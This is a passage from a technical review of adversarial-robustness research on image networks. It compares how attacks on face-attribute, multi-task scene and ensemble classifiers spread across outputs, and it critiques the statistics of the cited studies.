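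Attractive may also change so often because its score is usually close to zero. Suppose that a share p of the faces that look alike to the network have the label +1 and the rest have −1. The score with the smallest average squared error is

p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

A face with a 5% chance of being labeled Chubby should therefore score −0.9 for Chubby, and one with a 60% chance of being labeled Attractive should score +0.2 for Attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that raising either score by 1 lowers the other by 0.3. An attack on Chubby has to raise that score by 0.9, which lowers Attractive by 0.27, from 0.2 to −0.07, and flips the Attractive answer too. An attack on Attractive only has to lower that score by 0.2, which raises Chubby by 0.06, to −0.84, and leaves the Chubby answer unchanged.

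The link in this example is equally strong in both directions, but only one attack also changes the other attribute. This is consistent with the results for the five attributes that no other attack affected. Each appeared in about 3% to 10% of the pictures in the 2022 label counts, so their scores should be close to −1 on most faces. An asymmetry between two attributes therefore doesn't establish that one depends on the other.

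Low scores are a less convincing explanation for No Beard, which is nearly certain on most clean-shaven faces and so should score close to +1. An attack on Goatee has to move the No Beard score almost as far as the Goatee score to flip it. That requires a very strong link between the two attributes, which entailment in the labels would produce.

### Is the shared network easier to attack?

The iterative version of FFA, with a PASS of at least 0.95, flipped 73.8% of MOON's correct answers and 59.7% of the separate networks' correct answers. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that a more accurate network is not necessarily more robust. Other figures from the same experiments are evidence against attributing MOON's higher rate to its shared layers. The table adds a second set of separate networks, trained with softmax loss, the usual choice for classification, instead of squared error.

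| | Separate, squared error | MOON, squared error | Separate, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 9.20% | 9.06% | 9.30% |
| Flipped by line search, PASS ≥ 0.95 | 36.6% | 44.0% | 57.2% |
| Flipped by iteration, PASS ≥ 0.95 | 59.7% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| Flipped by iteration, PASS ≥ 0.99 | 47.0% | 49.9% | 64.8% |
| Flipped by iteration, any PASS | 65.7% | 84.3% | 80.5% |

Separate networks with no shared layers became easier to flip than MOON at both similarity limits when their loss function was changed. The gap between MOON and the separate networks trained with squared error shrinks from 14 percentage points to 3 when only nearly invisible changes (PASS of at least 0.99) are counted.

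The last row suggests that the attack was failing. When the altered picture need not resemble the original, an attacker could replace it with another person's face, and so could flip any network whose output is yes for some faces and no for others. Yet iterative FFA failed to flip about a third of the separate networks' correct answers. The most likely reason is that the gradients became too small or misleading for the search to continue. MOON may therefore appear weaker partly because its gradients are easier to follow. These figures are weak evidence against the claim by Mao and colleagues that extra tasks can make a network harder to fool.

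### When the attack is on the class label

An attack on an object's class can also change its predicted attributes. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) tested this on birds, animals and everyday objects in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*. They computed perturbations that made a ResNet-152 misclassify images, then predicted attributes from the same network's features. In one example, the network classified a painted bunting with a red belly and a blue head as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed to "white belly" and "white head".

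The change was often incomplete. For animals, the predicted attributes moved less than the distance between the true attributes of the two classes. The weakest attack lowered the bird classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%, but a second classifier that identified the bird from its predicted attributes lost only about 20 percentage points. The predicted attributes therefore still contained information about the real bird when the first classifier mislabeled it.

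This design makes some link between class and attributes almost inevitable. The attribute predictor takes its input from the network under attack, so it receives the altered features. It also learned from a single list of attributes per class, so every training picture of a painted bunting was labeled "blue head". Gulshad and colleagues show that errors in the class label spread to the attributes in such a system, but they can't separate the effect of the shared features from the effect of the per-class labels.

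### A newer test on faces

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between separate and shared networks on face attributes. The closest, *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024), tested only a shared network, a ResNet-18 with heads for five CelebA attributes. Its attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

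They measured accuracy on each attribute under three kinds of attack. The first targeted one of the other four attributes, and they averaged the results over the four. The second targeted no particular attribute and pushed the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values. The third, their own method, was designed to ruin predictions of one attribute and preserve the rest.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Attack on another attribute | Features distorted | Attack on this attribute only | Other four during that attack |
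|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.7 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 37.4 | 99.8 |
| Wavy Hair | 81.2 | 59.2 | 56.5 | 23.7 | 99.8 |
| Wearing Lipstick | 93.0 | 51.7 | 60.3 | 38.6 | 99.8 |
| Smiling | 92.1 | 68.3 | 73.8 | 30.6 | 99.8 |
| Black Hair | 88.2 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 99.7 |

Attacks on another attribute reduced average accuracy from 90% to 64%, as did indiscriminate distortion of the features. Even Smiling, which has no obvious connection with hair colour or sex, lost 24 points. Much of the spread in this network could therefore come from general disruption of the backbone rather than learned links between particular attributes. Wearing Lipstick is a possible exception, since attacks on other attributes reduced its accuracy more than the distortion did. Few men in the photographs wear lipstick, so a link with Male would be unsurprising, but the averages don't show which attack was responsible.

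The last two columns come from a method that first retrains a copy of the backbone on four attributes, so that its features lose information about the fifth. The attacker then computes a perturbation that moves the original backbone's features in the same direction, with a penalty for errors on the four attributes. Unlike FFA's protective terms, this penalty has a nonzero gradient from the first step, because it measures error against the true labels rather than the network's own current scores. That probably also helps explain why accuracy on those four attributes was higher than it was without an attack.

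Sharing a backbone therefore doesn't force the predictions for these attributes to fail together. A perturbation within the same limit can ruin one prediction and leave four intact, even when some of the attributes are correlated in the training pictures. This was impossible in the linear stop-sign example, because shape and colour matched on every picture. Lipstick and sex match less closely, so the heads can differ somewhat. Zhe and colleagues did not include a pair like Goatee and No Beard, in which one answer rules out the other, so we don't know whether the method could reliably separate those.

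## Street and indoor scenes: whether adding tasks makes a network harder to fool

Networks for cars and robots often make predictions for every pixel of a scene. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian, depth estimation assigns it a distance, and surface-normal prediction assigns it the direction the surface faces at that point. All three tasks can share one backbone, which saves computing power.

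In the face experiments, an attack on one output of a shared network often changed others, so adding outputs might give an attacker more to damage. Mao and colleagues argue that training a network on several tasks makes it harder to fool, and that deep networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested this on many more networks and found that adding a task can make a network harder to fool, make it easier to fool or have no effect.

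Both groups mostly measure how badly a network performs a chosen task under attack, not how often two tasks fail on the same image. The dispute is still relevant to joint failure, because if extra tasks protected every output, each task would fail less often and there would be fewer images on which two could fail together.

### When the tasks' gradients cancel

Mao and colleagues' theorem covers very small perturbations and equally weighted tasks. Under these conditions, a network's vulnerability depends on the size of the joint gradient R, which is the average of the M tasks' gradients. If the task gradients have mean zero, the same distribution and correlation ρ between every pair, R is √((1+(M−1)ρ)/M) times as large as a single task's gradient. For four tasks, this ratio is 0.5 when the gradients are uncorrelated and 0.92 when ρ = 0.8, so at the higher correlation the added tasks provide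 almost no protection. Depth and surface normals describe the same surfaces, so their gradients may well be correlated.

The benefit also depends on averaging the losses. When an attacker targets four equal, uncorrelated tasks jointly, each loss rises half as much as it would under an attack on that task alone, so each task is harder to fool. But the sum of the four losses rises twice as much as a single loss would under its own attack.

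Mao and colleagues justify the zero mean by noting that the network has converged. But convergence concerns the total loss and the network's weights, and it doesn't guarantee that each task's gradient with respect to the pixels averages zero. This matters little, because the calculation needs only the average product of each pair of gradients. The assumption that the gradients are equal in size matters more. Suppose we start with a task whose gradient has size 1 and add a second task with an uncorrelated gradient of size 3. The joint gradient then has size √(1² + 3²)/2, or about 1.58, so adding the task makes the network more vulnerable by this measure.

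### Attacks on every task at once

Mao and colleagues first tested a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes. They treated the prediction for each pixel as a separate task and attacked random subsets of the pixels. As the subsets grew, the gradient shrank and accuracy under attack rose. The gains were fastest when the pixels were few and far apart. This fits the theorem, since nearby pixels have more strongly correlated outputs.

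They then added whole tasks. They scored segmentation by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area of their union, then averaging over the classes, so a perfect score is 100. A network trained only on segmentation scored 44.77 on ordinary pictures and 15.75 under PGD. Adding depth estimation raised the score under attack to 16.01, and adding image reconstruction (outputting the input picture) raised it to 16.36. Depth estimation benefited more from the added tasks, with its error under attack falling from 6.81 in a depth-only network to 5.81 in one trained on all three tasks. Mao and colleagues report segmentation gains of up to 7 points when all tasks are under attack.

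These comparisons are biased in favour of the multi-task networks. The perturbation applied to the segmentation-only network is designed only to damage segmentation, whereas the one applied to the other networks must also damage depth. Some improvement would therefore appear even if the added task did not protect segmentation.

On Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes labelled for many tasks, the joint gradient shrank as Mao and colleagues added tasks, except when they added depth. They attribute the exception to depth's wide range of values, which leads to larger losses and gradients. The tasks' gradients were therefore unequal in size, which foreshadowed the later dispute.

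### Attacks on one task

The theorem gives no reason to expect an added task to help when an attack targets only segmentation. Any protection has to come from how training on the second task changes the backbone. To test for this protection, Mao and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

On Cityscapes, a 100-step PGD attack reduced the overlap score of a segmentation-only network from 48.58 to 10.15. The score fell from 49.61 to 11.22 in a network that had also learned to reconstruct its input. For depth, the same attack increased the error from 1.80 to 10.80 in a single-task network, and from 1.79 to 9.69 in a network that had also learned segmentation. That network's advantage stayed between 10% and 13% as the attack went from 10 steps to 100, so it probably isn't the result of stopping the attack too early.

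These gains are small compared with those from adversarial training, or training on perturbed pictures. Under Houdini, an attack that directly targets the overlap score, the ordinary segmentation network scored 5.04 and the one with image reconstruction added scored 6.24. An adversarially trained segmentation network scored 17.05, and adding depth estimation to the adversarial training raised this to 19.45. However, adversarial training lowered the single-task score on ordinary pictures from 48.58 to 41.95, whereas adding a task mostly left ordinary performance intact.

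A larger experiment on Taskonomy paired each of eleven tasks with each of the other ten. In 90 of the 110 networks, the main task did better under attack than in a network trained on that task alone. The average relative improvement across all 110 pairs was about 10%. Segmentation improved with every partner. Its overlap score under attack rose from 13.4 to 19.3 when the partner was depth, but only to 13.8 when the partner was 3D keypoint detection. Image reconstruction did slightly worse on average.

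The count of 90 should be compared with roughly 73 rather than 55, because Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the added task in each pair, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept whichever gave the more robust network. If the added task had no effect and results varied only between training runs, the better of two runs would beat a single run two times in three, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. The ten pairs for each main task also share one baseline, so an unlucky baseline could produce ten apparent gains. The result still points towards a benefit.

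### Partners that help and partners that hurt

Ghamizi and colleagues trained 935 multi-task networks on the same eleven Taskonomy tasks. Most used a ResNet-18 backbone with equal task weights. Their standard attack was PGD with 25 steps and a limit of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, twice the limit in the single-task experiments of Mao and colleagues. They measured relative vulnerability:

v = (error under attack − original error) / original error

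A value of 5 means that the attack added five times the original error.

The table shows results for five tasks, each trained alone and with each of the other four, when the attack targets only the main task. Depth is measured both along the camera's line of view and in a straight line from the camera. Occlusion edges are the outlines where one object hides another. Auto-PGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

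| Task under attack | PGD, trained alone | PGD, with a partner | Partners that helped | Auto-PGD, trained alone | Auto-PGD, with a partner | Partners that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0 of 4 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 | 1 of 4 |
| Depth along the view | 5.61 | 5.28–6.88 | 1 of 4 | 23.88 | 13.50–24.98 | 2 of 4 |
| Straight-line depth | 6.40 | 5.93–8.31 | 2 of 4 | 20.15 | 15.08–26.00 | 2 of 4 |
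| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43–9.48 | 4 of 4 | 19.02 | 12.99–17.76 | 4 of 4 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93–19.29 | 4 of 4 | 81.77 | 135.4–171.8 | 0 of 4 |

Adding a partner task reduced vulnerability in 11 of 20 cases under PGD and in 9 of 20 under Auto-PGD. This supports Ghamizi and colleagues' main claim that adding a task doesn't reliably help. But every partner task helped surface normals, so the results don't support their stronger statement that single-task networks are no more vulnerable than multi-task ones under this kind of attack.

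Whether adding a task protects edge detection can depend on the attack. All four partner tasks seemed to protect it against PGD, but all four made it more vulnerable to the stronger attack, Auto-PGD. PGD also did much less damage to depth estimation than was possible. The same single-task network had a relative vulnerability of 5.61 under PGD and 23.88 under Auto-PGD.

The segmentation row is doubtful evidence of harm. Segmentation error is one minus the overlap (here on a scale of 0 to 1), so it can't exceed 1. If an attack destroys all the overlap, v equals overlap/(1 − overlap), using the overlap before the attack. This is 0.82 for a network that started at 0.45 and 0.96 for one that started at 0.49. A network can therefore appear more vulnerable simply because it was more accurate before the attack. On Taskonomy, Mao and colleagues found that every added task raised the ordinary segmentation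 score, from 43.2 to between 44.5 and 46.4.

### What makes a partner useful

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They trained networks on five tasks, then attacked one task, then two, and so on up to five. The vulnerability of the joint loss often rose as they attacked more tasks. In two of the four sequences they show, most of the increase came when they added segmentation.

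The rise itself may not contradict the theorem. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the joint loss as a sum in one passage but weight the tasks by 1/N in another. The theorem also predicts an increase if they plotted the sum. The jump at segmentation is better evidence for their view, because the theorem treats all tasks as interchangeable.

They also derive a bound on how much one more task can increase vulnerability. With equal weights and a perturbation limit ε, the increase is at most ε times the new task's gradient size plus the largest gradient size among the existing tasks. This bound is always positive, so it can't distinguish a task that helps from one that harms. The triangle inequality gives a tighter result when the joint loss is an average. Going from N tasks to N + 1, with r_new as the new task's gradient,

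increase in size of R ≤ (size of r_new − size of R) / (N + 1)

When a task is added, the joint gradient can grow only if the new task's own gradient is larger than the current joint gradient. So Ghamizi and colleagues are right that the added task's vulnerability matters for attacks on all tasks at once.

Their rule works less well for attacks on one task. Segmentation caused the largest jumps in joint vulnerability, yet under PGD it was the best partner for both surface normals and occlusion edges. Under Auto-PGD, the two depth measures were each other's best partners. These tasks are nearly identical, so their gradients should be strongly correlated, and the theorem guarantees the least benefit in that case. Training on a near-duplicate task may protect depth in some other way, perhaps by making the backbone's depth features more stable, but neither study tested this.

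Attacking both tasks at once can also exaggerate how much protection a vulnerable second task provides. In a network trained on segmentation and depth, PGD increased depth error by 5.74 times its original value when it targeted only depth, but by 1.99 times when it targeted both tasks. Segmentation apparently dominated the joint loss, so the perturbation was directed less at depth. An attack that Ghamizi and colleagues designed to balance the tasks increased depth error by 12.86 times its original value.

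### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

Ghamizi and colleagues also tried changing the task weights during training, using values earlier researchers had chosen for accuracy on ordinary pictures. This appeared to work very well against PGD. All twenty task pairs became less vulnerable than their equally weighted versions. Relative vulnerability for depth along the view fell from 5.28–6.88 to 1.25–2.00, depending on the partner task.

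The gains for depth nearly disappeared against Auto-PGD. Vulnerability ranged from 13.08 to 23.90 with the new weights and from 13.50 to 24.98 without them. The balanced attack also removed most of the benefit. Reweighting probably made the gradients less useful to ordinary PGD without making the network much harder to fool.

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the remaining option is to add less vulnerable tasks, and that every task has at least one partner that reduces vulnerability. Their results for edges contradict the second claim, because no partner helped against Auto-PGD with either set of weights. They also found that vulnerability in a ResNet-18 predicted vulnerability in the larger ResNet-50 well, with a correlation of 0.94 across task combinations, so the smaller network could be used to choose partners with less computation.

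### Where each side is right

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mao and colleagues attacked one task with a limit on pixel changes of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable protection above that limit. Mao and colleagues also tuned the weight of the added task for robustness, while Ghamizi and colleagues started from equal weights. Network size mattered too. In ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when one task was attacked, so gains in a small network are poor evidence that a larger one will benefit.

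Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed the benefit of added tasks under attacks with an l2 limit, which restricts the combined change to the whole picture, but not under the usual limit on each pixel. They attribute the difference to the type of limit, but the size of the perturbation is a more likely explanation. They give the same number, 8/255, for both limits. For a 256 × 256 colour picture, a limit of 8/255 on each value allows a combined change about 440 times larger than an l2 limit of 8/255. If they did use the same number for both, their l2 attacks were extremely weak, which fits the theorem's assumption of very small perturbations.

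### Blur, noise and weather

Robustness to attacks need not carry over to ordinary image damage. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared single-task and multi-task backbones on images with added noise, blur and weather effects at five levels of severity. It used two network designs, SegNet and DeepLabV3+, and two datasets, Cityscapes and NYUv2. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes labelled for segmentation, depth and surface normals.

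The researchers trained the backbones on clean pictures, froze them, and retrained the heads on damaged pictures. The experiment therefore shows how much useful information the features retain when pictures are damaged, but not how often a network's tasks would fail together in fog without that retraining.

With equal task weights, the multi-task backbone lost less of its original performance than the single-task backbones for SegNet on Cityscapes and for DeepLabV3+ on NYUv2. For DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, it did better on depth and slightly worse on segmentation. For SegNet on NYUv2, the single-task backbones were better on depth. Elich and colleagues found no consistent pattern by task or type of damage, and suggest that the dataset and network matter more than how the tasks are balanced. Yet for SegNet on Cityscapes, the multi-task backbone's advantage in segmentation reversed under all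 five other balancing methods.

Measuring losses relative to clean performance is also misleading here. For DeepLabV3+ on NYUv2, the equally weighted multi-task network lost a smaller share of its performance than the single-task network because it started from a lower level. Its results on damaged pictures were worse on every reported measure. For example, its overlap score was 36.4, compared with 37.9 for the single-task network. These experiments give little reason to expect adding tasks to protect a network against bad weather or a poor camera.

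### Harming one task and sparing the rest

Zhe and colleagues' selective attack on face attributes showed that tasks with a shared backbone need not fail together. The attacker made a hidden task fail with access to the backbone and some of the other tasks, but not to the hidden task's output or labels. On photographs of clothing, accuracy fell from 82% to 19% for garment type and from 86% to 18% for sleeve length. The tasks the attacker could see stayed above 93% on average. With more complex heads, the visible clothing tasks lost about 2 to 8 percentage points. Keeping an output secret is therefore weak protection if the backbone is public, as many pretrained backbones are.

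Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, tested selective attacks on scenes. For each task, they compared an ordinary single-task attack with one that also aimed to preserve the other tasks. The table gives their NYUv2 results for PGD with a perturbation limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Surface-normal error (lower is better) |
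|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Segmentation, ordinary | 17.04 | 63.80 | 30.97 |
| Segmentation, selective | 18.33 | 37.45 | 23.31 |
| Depth, ordinary | 24.15 | 167.40 | 34.39 |
| Depth, selective | 47.67 | 168.69 | 23.36 |
| Surface normals, ordinary | 28.88 | 71.44 | 53.88 |
| Surface normals, selective | 46.98 | 39.58 | 53.87 |

The ordinary attacks damaged every task. An attack on depth, for example, roughly halved the segmentation score. The selective attacks did about as much harm to their target and left the other two tasks at their original level or slightly better. The same pattern appeared on Cityscapes, where the selective attacks often harmed the target more than the ordinary ones. Since any perturbation available to a selective attack is also available to an ordinary one, the ordinary search must sometimes have missed the most damaging perturbation.

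Guo and colleagues report similar results for adversarially trained networks. That comparison is less reliable because they list identical unattacked scores for the defended and undefended networks. Adversarial training usually changes those scores, as it did for Mao and colleagues.

In scene networks too, damage to other tasks is common, but a shared backbone doesn't make it inevitable. Even when two tasks' gradients on a picture point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, a very small perturbation can raise the first task's loss by √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the greatest possible amount without changing the second task's loss. Such a perturbation is impossible only when the gradients lie along the same line, as they did in the linear stop-sign example.

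Some of the spared tasks did better under selective attack than on the original pictures, so the perturbation must have been helping them as well as avoiding harm. The selective results therefore don't establish that the backbone keeps the tasks' features separate. They also don't show what spreads the damage in an ordinary attack, where learned links between tasks, overlapping features and general disruption could all contribute. A system that compares its outputs might detect a selective attack, because the correct depth map conflicts with the false segmentation.

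## Ensembles of image classifiers that err on the same images

In the face and scene experiments, each output predicted something different about a picture. The members of an ensemble normally all predict the same thing, and they usually have separate layers, so any tendency to err together has to come from the pictures, the labels or what the networks learned from them.

### How much a vote can correct

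Suppose three networks each misidentify 10% of traffic signs, and the system uses the majority answer. If the errors are independent, exactly two networks are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of images, and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8%.

If all three networks share one outcome, right or wrong, on a random half of the images and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4% of images. Any two networks are both wrong on 5.5% of images, so the joint-failure formula gives a pairwise ρ of 0.5. If the three networks always agree, the majority is wrong on 10% of images, the same as a single network.

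Pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how well a vote works. ρ is also 0.5 in the earlier example of shared difficulty, where 2 images in 11 are hard and each network errs on 55% of those. Voting helps on an image only if the members are more likely to be right than wrong, so a majority of three does slightly worse here than a single network, erring on 57.5% of the hard images, or 10.5% of all images. With more voters, the error rises towards 18%, the share of hard images. When the networks instead share one outcome on a random half of the images, adding voters would lower the error towards 5%.

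Voting can also fail when errors are nested. Suppose three networks err on 5%, 10% and 20% of images, and each network's errors include all the errors of the more accurate ones. The majority is wrong exactly when the second-best network is wrong, so the best network alone would do better. Something close to this may happen on ImageNet. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding by Mania and Sra that the errors of more accurate models are typically a subset of those of less accurate ones.

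All these figures hold only if the two wrong networks give the same answer and so outvote the right one. If one network labels a stop sign "yield", another labels it "no entry", and the third is right, the vote splits three ways, and the system can at least detect that something is wrong.

### Comparing agreement with chance

Two accurate models agree on most images because both are usually right. If each errs independently on 5% of images, chance alone predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them.

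*Error consistency* corrects for this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to the record of which images each model got wrong:

κ = (o − c) / (1 − c)

Here o is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c is the share that independent errors would give, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images. The two models above have a κ of 0. Two weaker models that each err on 40% of images and agree on 75% have a κ of (0.75 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.48, even though they agree on fewer images.

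Raw agreement also rises slowly as shared errors increase. For two voters with 10% error rates, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 increases agreement from 82% to 91%, while joint failures increase from 1% to 5.5%. κ rises from 0 to 0.5, because it equals ρ when both error rates are the same.

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists κ and ρ among several measures of diversity. (Its printed formula for κ has a slightly different denominator, which is correct only when the two models are equally accurate.) They observed that a high κ helps identify bad ensembles, but a low average κ doesn't guarantee the most accurate one. The examples with equal ρ but different voting results show why.

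Faulty labels can inflate either measure. Two perfect classifiers tested against labels that are wrong on 5% of images would both appear to err on that 5%, giving a κ of 1. Peychev and colleagues describe an expert review of 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models on ImageNet. In 298 of them, the model's answer was correct, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

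Mania and colleagues (2019), as summarized by Peychev and colleagues, found that the errors of independently trained models correlate well beyond what their accuracy predicts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that convolutional networks make remarkably similar errors to one another, but that the consistency between their errors and people's is barely above chance. Much of what makes an image hard for these networks is therefore probably specific to them, since people and networks should otherwise err on the same images more often.

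### Shared data, shared cues and shared backbones

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measures error correlations between different kinds of model trained on the same data, between models of the same kind trained with overlapping inputs, and between models for different tasks built on the same pretrained network.

Seven classifiers were trained on 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on 500 others. The errors of the two convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other models. The errors of the two fully connected networks were also strongly correlated with each other, as were those of the two methods based on decision trees. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had errors that were weakly to moderately correlated with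 those of every other model.

All seven models learned from the same images, so a shared training set alone was not enough to produce strongly correlated errors. Li and colleagues did not train the same kind of model on different images, so they can't say how much the shared data contributed to the correlation. Their convolutional networks had only one or two convolutional layers, and the researchers chose not to optimise accuracy, partly to get more variation in the errors. They measured correlation with φ_K, a coefficient for categorical data that runs from 0 to 1 and isn't interchangeable with the ρ in the voting examples.

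The second experiment used house prices instead of images, but it bears more directly on shared cues. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict prices in California, leaving a different variable out of each. All the models had moderately to strongly correlated errors. The correlations were strong among the four models that each lacked only the age of the houses, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households. All four retained longitude, latitude and income, the most predictive variables. Models that depended on the same few strong cues therefore made similar errors, even though no two had the same inputs.

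The third situation involved eight pretrained image networks, including ResNets, VGGs and MobileNets. Each network received a separate small trainable layer for each of four datasets, which contained photographs, satellite images, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Error rates followed a similar pattern on all four. For example, they were consistently lower with the VGG backbones than with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101.

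Li and colleagues conclude that errors in a pretrained model carry over to the models built on it, but they only correlated average error rates across backbones. This shows that a backbone that works well for one dataset tends to work well for the others. They did not test whether two classifiers with the same backbone err on the same images. Testing that would require several classifiers for one task, some with a common backbone and some without, all run on the same images.

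Peychev and colleagues cite two earlier findings on how much models' errors differ. Lopes and colleagues (2022) found that using different pretraining data and training objectives can significantly increase the diversity of errors. Andreassen and colleagues (2021) found that this diversity falls significantly during fine-tuning, when each model trains further on the final task. So two models with different pretraining may make more similar errors after fine-tuning on the same task.

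### Skis that are not in the picture

Objects that often appear together in photographs are one plausible source of shared errors. In an example from Peychev and colleagues, a model labels a photograph of a person in a ski mask in front of mountains as "ski", although the picture contains no skis.

To count co-occurrence errors automatically, they collected pairs of classes that appear together in multi-label images. They discarded pairs that appeared together only once and pairs of very similar classes, which left 1,019 pairs. They counted a wrong answer as a co-occurrence error if the predicted class was absent from the image but formed one of these pairs with a class that was present. They applied this test only after ruling out milder explanations, such as confusion between two similar instruments or an object outside ImageNet's classes.

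Among 962 models, co-occurrence explained up to 15% of the errors that the best ones made on man-made objects, and was the second-largest source of error the researchers identified for that group. Its share grew as models became more accurate, because other kinds of error fell faster. For animals and other organisms, its share was much smaller and stayed roughly constant.

The 15% figure is uncertain because the automatic test and human experts often classify individual errors differently. For one large vision transformer, experts attributed 52 errors to co-occurrence. The test put 7 of those in the same category, left 23 unexplained and gave milder explanations for the rest. It also attributed to co-occurrence 24 errors that the experts had explained differently. Some of this disagreement arises because an error can have several plausible causes and the test favours mild explanations. The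 test attributed 31 of the model's 378 errors to co-occurrence, fewer than the experts' 52, so it may underestimate how common these errors are.

Neither the test nor the experts can show that the mountains caused the answer "ski", because a classifier might have mistaken part of the mask or jacket for equipment. A better test would be to remove the mountains from the photograph and run the model again.

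Peychev and colleagues' main results don't show whether different models make co-occurrence errors on the same photographs. Co-occurrence could cause 15% of the errors in each of two models without the models sharing any of those errors. There is reason to expect overlap, because the models often train on the same photographs and the more accurate models' errors are usually among those of the less accurate ones. If most members of an ensemble have learned to associate snowy mountains with skis, a vote will repeat the mistake, but it will usually correct the mistake if only one member has.

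### When an attack on one member spares the others

An adversarial perturbation is a more demanding test, because its effect on other members directly measures whether it transfers. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) argued that a perturbation that fools one network need not fool others doing the same task. They built ensembles of ten networks and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities.

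The members differed in their random starting weights, in small variations of design, in the random resample of training pictures each network received, or in noise added to those pictures. A resample includes about 63% of the original pictures, with some repeated. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an eight-step, PGD-like attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1.

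| Accuracy (%) | One network, attacked directly | Ensemble, attack on one member | Ensemble, attack using the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 12 | 52 | 68 |
| Slightly different designs | 11 | 53 | 68 |
| Resampled training pictures | 13 | 56 | 72 |
| Noisy training pictures | 31 | 67 | 73 |

The ensembles clearly did better than single networks. Small differences in design added almost nothing to the effect of different starting weights. Resampling the training images helped slightly, which is modest evidence that sharing less training data reduces transfer. Noise helped most, but it also made each network harder to fool on its own and reduced the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images from 84% to 77%.

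The last column should have made Strauss and colleagues doubt the defence. An attack that uses all ten networks' gradients has more information than an attack on one, yet it did less damage. They found this surprising and suggested that the gradients point towards different solutions and block one another. Another likely reason is that a network's loss gradient is often small when the network is confidently right and larger once it is wrong, so the members that the attack has already fooled can dominate the average gradient. In either case, the high accuracy may come from a poor search for perturbations. With a single-step attack, the average gradient did more damage, as one would expect. It reduced the first ensemble's accuracy to 33%, compared with 45% for the attack on one member.

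A later experiment supports this interpretation. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) attacked similar ensembles of 6 and 16 independent networks on CIFAR-10, using 200 steps of PGD and a limit of 0.031. Accuracy fell to 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively. The larger limit explains some of the difference from the earlier results, but ten or so separately trained networks evidently provide little protection against a strong attack on all of them.

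### Attackers who know the defence

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) had already demonstrated the general problem by testing three combined defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. One was an ensemble of classifiers for handwritten digits, made up of a generalist that could recognise all ten digits and twenty specialists that could each recognise only some of them. Its designers reasoned that a perturbation could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once. If the classifiers disagreed, the system's confidence would drop, and it could reject the image.

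He et al. searched for a small change to the image that minimised the summed loss for a chosen wrong digit across every network that could output that digit. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, and all the relevant networks gave the wrong digit with high confidence. They measured the size of each change as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The average was 3.87 for the ensemble and 3.65 for a single network, so the twenty additional networks increased the change an attacker needed by only 6%.

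The second defence ran a single network on the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and checked whether its predictions disagreed. The third combined three detectors of adversarial perturbations and raised an alarm if any of them did. He and colleagues defeated both on every image too. The three detectors increased the change needed for an attack by 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but the change remained imperceptible.

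How often a perturbation designed for one detector also evaded another varied widely. Perturbations designed to evade one of the stronger detectors also evaded the weakest 96% of the time and the other strong one 43% of the time. Those designed for the weakest evaded the strong ones 18% and 21% of the time. The high rates may reflect the weakness of one detector more than any similarity between detectors.

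### Why separately trained networks can fail alike

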